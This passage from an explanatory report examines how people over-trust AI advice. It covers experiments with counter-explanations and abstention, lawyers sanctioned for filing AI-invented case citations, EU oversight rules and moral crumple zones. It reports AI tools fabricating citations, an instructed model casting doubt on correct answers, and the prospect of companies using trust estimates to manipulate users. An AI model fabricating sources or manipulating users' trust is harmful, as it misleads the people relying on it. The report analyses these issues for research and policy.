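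These methods would probably work less well in a deployed assistant, because all five used information about whether the AI had been right. Someone asking for a diagnosis or legal advice may not learn the right answer for months, and the assistant may never learn it. Other signals might work better. Srinivasan and Thomason cite work by Swaroop and colleagues, who used test questions to find out how likely each user was to over-rely. An assistant could occasionally ask such questions, although people with work to finish may not welcome them.

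### How people question answers in real conversations

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined what an assistant might learn from users' replies. They collected 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message, from conversations that people had shared publicly or agreed to make available. In 368,644 of these pairs, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. A language model sorted these replies into three kinds:

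- *checking*, such as asking for a source or whether the assistant was sure
- *challenging*, such as pointing out an error or proposing a different answer
- *accepting*, which meant carrying on without visibly doing either

Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of these replies. The remaining share does not measure overtrust, because the answer may have been right or the user may have checked it elsewhere. One person reviewed a sample of the replies that the language model had labelled as checking or challenging, and agreed with about nine in ten of the labels. Nobody measured how many such replies the model had missed.

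The wording of an answer was only weakly associated with what users did next. When an answer expressed uncertainty, the ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 4% higher. When the assistant suggested verifying something, both ratios were nearly a quarter higher. An increase of that size would raise the overall share of replies that checked or challenged from about 29% to 33%. The suggestion may not have caused even this small difference, since assistants may suggest verification mostly on questions that users would have doubted anyway.

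About 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a written web address, so users often had little they could check. The detection of these appeals was imprecise, and the records did not always preserve sources. Even so, an assistant that responds to high trust with another unsourced appeal to experts would give users nothing to check.

Users questioned answers far more in some conversations than in others. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, they checked or challenged more than 70% of answers. When a user expressed doubt in one reply, the chance of doubt in the next was 25 percentage points higher, mostly because some conversations were more sceptical throughout. Within a single conversation of at least five relevant exchanges, one sceptical reply barely predicted another. An assistant might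 therefore learn more from a whole conversation than from the latest message.

But general facts about a conversation also predict users' replies poorly. The topic, the type of request and the stage of the conversation scored 0.59, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the features of the assistant's answer scored 0.55.

### When the assistant gives no advice

An assistant can also *abstain*, giving no advice when its answer is likely to be wrong. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, but in only 10 of the 20 where it is least certain. If it abstains in those 20, it is right in 70 of the other 80, or 87.5%. Users receive 10 pieces of wrong advice instead of 20, but lose 10 pieces of right advice. This works only if the AI can identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

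Abstaining can also affect how people treat later advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 455 people made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card, each with two good options. One group received advice every time. The other had read that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and twice saw the message "No advice available." For the last two decisions, both groups received advice, which always recommended a good option that the participant had not chosen.

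| Participants | Accepted later advice, AI always advised | Accepted later advice, AI had abstained |
|---|---|---|
| The 115 who rated their financial skill highest | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| The other 340 | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Self-rated experts and other participants responded significantly differently to abstention, but the fall among the 340 could be due to chance. How expert people felt seems to have mattered, since their actual accuracy did not predict their response. Among self-rated experts who had started with a poor option, abstention apparently prevented a decline in acceptance. When the AI always advised, they accepted 57% of its advice early on and 41% later. When it sometimes abstained, acceptance went from 61% to 67%.

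Wolczynski and colleagues argue that constant advice tires confident people because they have to keep weighing it against their own judgment. The self-rated experts reported less mental burden when the AI sometimes abstained. But in the statistical analysis, the lower burden accounted for an increase in acceptance of only about 2 percentage points, compared with an overall difference of 15. The group that always received advice may also have lost patience because, on two decisions, the AI recommended a second good option instead of abstaining, even to people who had already chosen one just as good.

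The result is a reason for caution about overtrust. All the advice in the experiment was sound, and the AI abstained at random, so nobody could follow a wrong recommendation. If abstaining makes confident people more receptive to an AI's advice, they may also accept more of the wrong advice it still gives.

### Usefulness, blame and rejected good advice

People consult an assistant to save effort, and one that keeps handing decisions back saves them less. Developers also have a commercial reason to avoid visible doubt. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which the people who rate answers for training often preferred confident answers, whether or not those answers were right. An assistant can partly avoid these problems by intervening selectively. In the experiments with explanations, interventions worked better when limited to moments of very high or low trust than when used on every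 problem. The assistant can also keep its recommendation and add a reason for doubt. But the available methods are poor at identifying the right moments to intervene.

Users may also suspect that an assistant is protecting its maker. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that a company selling an assistant to doctors might worry more about overreliance than underreliance because of legal liability. Such a company would gain from reminders that "the decision is yours" even if the reminders made doctors reject good advice. A counter-explanation is less open to this suspicion because it gives the doctor something to use, such as a symptom that points to another disease. Researchers do not seem to have tested whether a responsibility message would help if an assistant gave it only to people who trust it too much.

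Interventions can also make people reject correct advice, which does more harm the more often the AI is right. Suppose a person answers 67% of two-option questions correctly, as Srinivasan and Thomason's lay participants did, and her errors are independent of the AI's. If the AI is right 71% of the time, it is right in about 55% of their disagreements. If the AI is right 95% of the time, that share rises to about 90%. A counter-explanation that helped people using the less accurate AI could therefore easily harm people using the more accurate one.

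High trust in the stronger AI might also be justified. Srinivasan and Thomason intervened whenever trust was above 8, regardless of how reliable the AI was, and they suggest that future systems should compare the user's trust with the AI's reliability.

Counter-explanations also raise an honesty problem. The researchers told GPT-4o to argue against each answer even if it was right. One question asked which property of water makes it a good solvent for salts. The AI correctly chose strong polarity, but the counter-explanation added that low pH could help some salts dissolve, which invites doubt about a settled fact. Tech Policy Press' *AI Trustwashing Changes How Consumers Judge Credibility* recommends short prompts that present alternative views or highlight uncertainty, but not on subjects such as vaccine safety, where it calls for authoritative guidance from assistants. An assistant could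 follow this by raising only doubts that the evidence supports. Such counter-explanations might work better or worse than the ones in the experiments, which appeared whether or not there was a good reason for doubt.

A company could use an assistant's trust estimates to manipulate users, for example by reassuring them whenever their trust fell, whether or not the product deserved it. Srinivasan and Thomason reject such uses and want developers to tell users that the assistant is modelling their trust. Their own "thinking" message could mislead users, since the AI did no extra reasoning during the delay. But telling users about the modelling could change how they respond to it. People who know that high trust ratings bring counter-explanations might take a counter-explanation as a sign to be careful, or report lower trust to stop seeing them.

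## What happens when the user's responsibility is legally real?

An AI system can tell users that they are responsible, but it cannot penalize them for mistakes. Lawyers are personally responsible for what they file, whether or not anyone reminds them, and courts can fine them, suspend them or decide the case against their clients. Yet lawyers have kept filing citations that AI systems invented. Legal responsibility therefore does not eliminate this error, but nobody knows how many such errors it prevents.

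### The duty to verify

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an American lawyer who signs a court document certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that the document's arguments have a basis in law. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), a federal appeals court held that lawyers must read the authorities they rely on and confirm that those authorities are valid.

The American Bar Association (ABA), the main national association of American lawyers, explained how ethics rules apply to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. The opinion is advisory, because the states make the binding rules. Robinson+Cole's *American Bar Association Issues Formal Opinion on Use of Generative AI Tools* lists the seven existing duties it covers. In outline, lawyers must:

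- understand reasonably well what an AI tool can and cannot do
- protect confidential information that they enter into it
- tell clients about their use of AI where the circumstances call for it
- make only claims that have a basis in law and fact
- be truthful with the court, and correct false statements they have made to it
- supervise how their colleagues and staff use AI
- charge reasonable fees, without billing for hours that the AI saved

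LawNext's *In first ethics ruling on gen AI, ABA says lawyers must have* (2024) quotes the rule that lawyers should never submit AI output without "an appropriate degree of independent verification or review". The appropriate degree depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer may check less if earlier testing gives her a reasonable basis for relying on the tool.

Williams (2026) argues in *From Process to Evidence* that lawyers lack the evidence they need to apply this standard. Existing studies measure how often particular tools failed at one point in time, but not how serious the errors were or how easily a reviewer would have noticed them. A lawyer who has used a tool successfully to summarise short documents may wrongly assume that it can also draft an argument from long ones.

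Lawyers who must check an AI's draft can easily catch invented citations by looking up each case in a database. But if the AI has left out an important precedent, nothing in the draft reveals the gap, and they have to repeat the research to find it. Williams concludes that reviewing the output cannot catch such omissions even in principle.

### A lawyer who kept filing invented cases

In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two lawyers cited decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court questioned the citations, they submitted what they claimed were copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also generated. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, as Charlotin records in *AI Hallucination Cases*, his public database of such cases.

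A later case shows that a direct warning can achieve little. Federal judge Katherine Polk Failla describes it in her February 2026 opinion in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*. In June 2025, the lawyer for Affable Avenue, which faced a trademark claim, filed a brief with many false citations. Of the 60 cases he cited, 14 did not exist, according to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026).

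Another defendant's lawyer noticed the errors and emailed him a list. He replied that he could not verify some citations because he had cancelled an expensive research subscription, and he asked the other lawyer to check his new draft. When the court ordered him to explain himself, he compared his duty to that of ancient scribes and wrote that he had "failed in that sacred trust". In the same document, he attributed a sentence from an article on a law firm's website to the *Mata* decision.

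In July, Failla warned him that using new technology did not excuse him from verifying his cases. In August, he filed a proposed brief that cited another nonexistent case. At a hearing later that month, he testified that he had put his original brief through three rounds of AI review. He had never checked the citations himself, although he could have used research tools at a bar library.

Failla struck out Affable Avenue's submissions and entered a default judgment against the company. In October 2026, she also ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees to the lawyer who had reported him. She had reduced the fees by 10%, mainly because he worked alone and had limited means.

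This lawyer had a professional duty, an explicit warning and a lot to lose, and he still did not check. Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* reports Failla's remark that he sometimes claimed full responsibility but undermined this by minimising what he had done. So even a person's own claim of responsibility is poor evidence that he will verify anything. His case is extreme, however, and Failla imposed the severe sanction because the lawyer had repeated the error after warnings.

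Other cases suggest that difficulty in checking is seldom the problem. In November 2026, the European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer for two years from representing clients before it. According to The Irish Times' *Lawyer barred from European court over ‘numerous’ errors in submissions* (2026), the judges found that a cursory check of the court's own database would have exposed many of her errors. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, which Williams describes, a lawyer filed invented material even though the law firm's written policy required independent verification.

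### What the number of cases can show

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had identified 2,334 decisions worldwide on AI-generated falsehoods in court by 23 November 2026. Charlotin's database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, and a few in which AI use was only alleged. It therefore misses invented citations that nobody noticed or that the court did not mention.

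Many of the people involved are not lawyers. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the database's 1,492 American entries on 12 October 2026 and counted 885 that involved people representing themselves and 587 that involved lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports that 83% of such decisions in Canada involve people without a lawyer.

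The number of cases worldwide may now be falling. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools. If so, lawyers may not have become more careful.

But some of the decline may disappear as Charlotin adds older decisions. *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) put the total at about 712 at the end of 2025. If the quarterly figures go by the date of each decision, the database now contains 944 decisions from before 2026, so he must have found over 230 of them after the year ended. The most recent quarters are presumably incomplete too.

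These counts show that some lawyers file invented citations despite being liable, but not how many others liability stops. Suppose that lawyers prepare 100,000 briefs with AI in a year, that 5% of the drafts contain an invented citation, and that lawyers catch 90% of these before filing. Then 500 reach the courts. If lawyers would have caught only half without the threat of sanctions, 2,500 would have reached the courts, so liability prevented 2,000. But the count would also be 500 if professional pride alone would have made lawyers catch 90%, in which case liability prevented none.

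The number of invented citations can grow as more lawyers use AI, even if lawyers catch a larger share of them, so the rise since 2023 doesn't show that lawyers have become more careless. Williams cites a study of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which the share containing text that a detector flagged as AI-generated rose from about 1% in 2023 to 18% in 2026. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for invented citations, so they may be finding more of them.

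The penalties are usually modest, so these cases are a weak test of what severe liability could do. Vaquill found that 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers recorded a professional sanction. Among the 158 entries that recorded a payment, the median was $3,000, and some of those payments were awards of legal fees. In Canada, 77% of cases ended in a warning or no recorded sanction, although most of those involved people without lawyers.

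The simple model of checking described earlier shows why a fine alone may not be enough. If a lawyer thinks there is a 5% chance that her brief contains an invented case and a 50% chance that someone will notice, a $3,000 fine gives her an expected cost of

0.05 × 0.5 × $3,000 = $75

At the $575 hourly rate that Failla accepted as reasonable, $75 pays for about eight minutes of work, which is not enough to look up 60 cases. A lawyer who could lose her reputation or licence has far more reason to check, but only if she thinks about those risks before filing.

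New York may provide a better test. Since June 2026, its courts have offered judges a model rule under which people who use AI must carefully review their filings and make sure they contain no fabricated material. Researchers could audit a random sample of filings submitted to judges who have adopted the rule and judges who have not. The comparison would be imperfect because judges choose whether to adopt the rule, but the audit would also include filings that nobody had challenged.

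### What EU law requires of human oversight

Court rules make the lawyer who signs a document answer for it. European Union law on automated decisions mostly puts duties on organisations instead.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. For decisions based on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

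An organisation cannot escape Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The guidelines of Europe's data protection authorities require meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice went further in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, ruling that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan.

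Kupfer's notice to people choosing job applicants made the employer's duty sound like their own. Article 22 puts that duty on the employer, as the organisation that controls the data, although the employer may delegate the checking to a recruiter.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act concerns systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many of those used for recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices. Providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people who do this must be able to:

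- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse its output, or decide not to use the system
- intervene in its operation or stop it

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use a high-risk AI system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act sets no minimum time for these people to spend on each decision.

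Awareness of automation bias may also achieve less than the Act's drafters hoped, since Vicente and Matute found that people can know roughly how often an AI is wrong and still follow its wrong advice. An organisation could satisfy a narrow reading of the awareness requirement with a training slide. But Article 14 also requires *effective* oversight more broadly, and that should take evidence that overseers catch errors.

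The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for purposes the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices.

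### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that human operators can absorb the blame when an automated system fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision. The blame falls on the nearest person, even if she had little control over what happened. This protects the technology's reputation and the organisation behind it.

One of Elish's examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A light on the control panel led operators to think that a valve had closed, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the blame still fell on the operators. Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The autopilot had disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, leaving the pilots to fly by hand at high altitude, which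 they had seldom practised.

Elish's cases show how this happens, but not how often. The experiments on blame described earlier only partly support her argument. Observers assigned a person more responsibility when that person's partner was an AI rather than another human, but less when the person had less authority over the decision.

A responsibility message could help create a moral crumple zone. It costs a company almost nothing and may do little to prevent errors. After an error, though, the company has a written record that the user accepted responsibility, so it has less reason to improve the software or give staff more time.

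Ben Green makes a related criticism of governments in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He compared 41 policies that called for people to oversee algorithms with research on how people use algorithmic advice. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies make flawed algorithms seem acceptable because officials can point to the human who is supposed to catch the errors.

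Green wants institutions to carry the burden instead. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review this justification. Applied to responsibility messages, his proposal would require an agency to test whether a message reduces errors before relying on it as a safeguard.

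Companies that sell AI systems have a particular interest in making users responsible. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested AI tools for legal research that sellers had advertised as avoiding or eliminating invented citations. The tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of questions. The tests date from 2024, and newer tools probably do better. In its December 2024 terms of use, OpenAI told users to evaluate output for accuracy before relying on it.

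A lawyer who believes a seller's advertising and doesn't check the AI's output is at fault, but the seller gave her a reason to think that checking was unnecessary. National Magazine (2026), a Canadian legal publication, complains in an opinion piece that every institutional response has targeted the humans and left out the AI companies.

Disclaimers do not always shift the blame. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* recounts *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which the airline's chatbot misinformed a customer. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but the tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the website.

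### When is it fair to hold the user responsible?

One reply to Elish and Green is that a person must make the final decision. A judge cannot question a language model about why it cited a case, and a patient who receives the wrong treatment needs someone who can explain the decision and reverse it. The provider usually knows nothing about the individual case. If the user can also disclaim responsibility, nobody has to answer for the result. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a *responsibility gap* in 2004.

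This is a good argument for giving a person final authority, but it does not follow that this person should take all the blame. A hospital can make a doctor responsible for her diagnosis while remaining responsible for choosing the software, and the provider can be responsible for the software's defects. The reply also assumes that the person really can control the decision, which requires enough time to check the advice, the information to check it against, the competence to recognise an error, and the power to refuse the advice without being punished.

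Three users show how much these conditions can vary.

| | Lawyer with an AI-drafted brief | Person representing herself | Recruiter with a daily quota of AI-scored applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Usually enough to look up citations | Varies | Too little if the quota allows a minute for each |
| Information | Legal databases | Often no paid database | Enough only if the full application is easy to open |
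| Competence | Legal training | Often none | Depends on training |
| Power to refuse | Can rewrite the brief or decline to sign it | Can refuse, but may have no other help | Little if her manager penalises disagreement |

Lawyers who file invented citations generally meet all four conditions, so it is fair to hold them responsible. Affable Avenue's lawyer complained about the cost of databases, but he had access to a bar library. The sanction is less clearly fair to his client. The company lost its case because of errors in briefs that it had hired a professional to write, and it presumably had less control over them than he did.

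The same duty is harder to justify for people who represent themselves. In New York, judges who have adopted the model rule expect the same of them as of lawyers. Williams argues that verification duties fall most heavily on the people least able to carry them out. Courts could make the duty fairer by making it easier to fulfil. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools that anyone can use for these checks.

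If one of the conditions is missing, the organisation should supply it before telling the user she is responsible. If it cannot, for example because a decision must be made within a second, the human check is not a real safeguard, and the organisation should take responsibility for the system's errors itself.

### Following AI advice to avoid blame

A user who fears liability may choose the decision that is easiest to defend, even if another is more likely to be right. In medicine, this could lead doctors either to follow AI advice or to avoid it. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) argued in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* that American law at the time encouraged doctors to keep to standard care whatever the AI recommended. Doctors would then use AI mainly to confirm decisions they had already made, and patients would not benefit when the AI correctly recommended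 unusual care.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested part of this argument in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* They asked 2,000 American adults to judge, as jurors, a doctor who had received AI advice on a drug dose and whose patient had been harmed. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, jurors judged the doctor more favourably if he had accepted it. When the AI had recommended an unusual dose, they did not favour him in the same way for rejecting it. Doctors may therefore have less reason to avoid unusual AI advice than Price and colleagues feared.

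Radiologists seem to face greater legal risk when they ignore an AI. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025), mock jurors considered the case of a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient when an AI had detected the bleed, compared with 50% when the AI had also missed it and 56% when no AI was used. A radiologist who knows this has a reason to order further tests whenever the AI flags something, even if she thinks the AI is wrong.

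These experiments measured how jurors would react. A small experiment with practising radiologists comes closer to measuring what doctors do. In *Can Incorrect Artificial Intelligence (AI) Results Impact Radiologists, and If So, What Can We Do About It?* (2023), Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues had six radiologists judge whether patients needed a follow-up scan after a chest X-ray. The researchers supplied fake AI results, some of them wrong. In one session, they told the radiologists that the AI's results would stay on file, and in another that the results would not.

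When the AI wrongly flagged an X-ray, the radiologists recommended an unnecessary scan in 86.0% of cases if they thought the result would stay on file and 80.5% if they thought it would not. This difference is small but statistically significant, and it is consistent with people following an AI partly to avoid having to explain a recorded disagreement. When the AI wrongly cleared an X-ray, the radiologists missed 33.0% of the cases that needed a scan if they thought the result would stay on file and 26.7% if they thought it would not, but this difference could be due to chance.

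The experiment involved only six radiologists and put no real patients at risk, so it cannot show how common defensive use is in hospitals. A record of the AI's advice may also affect people for reasons unrelated to lawsuits, such as embarrassment in front of colleagues. Hospitals that keep such records could reduce the pressure to agree with the AI by also recording the doctor's reasons for overruling it, and by giving equal scrutiny to cases where she wrongly followed it and cases where she wrongly overruled it.
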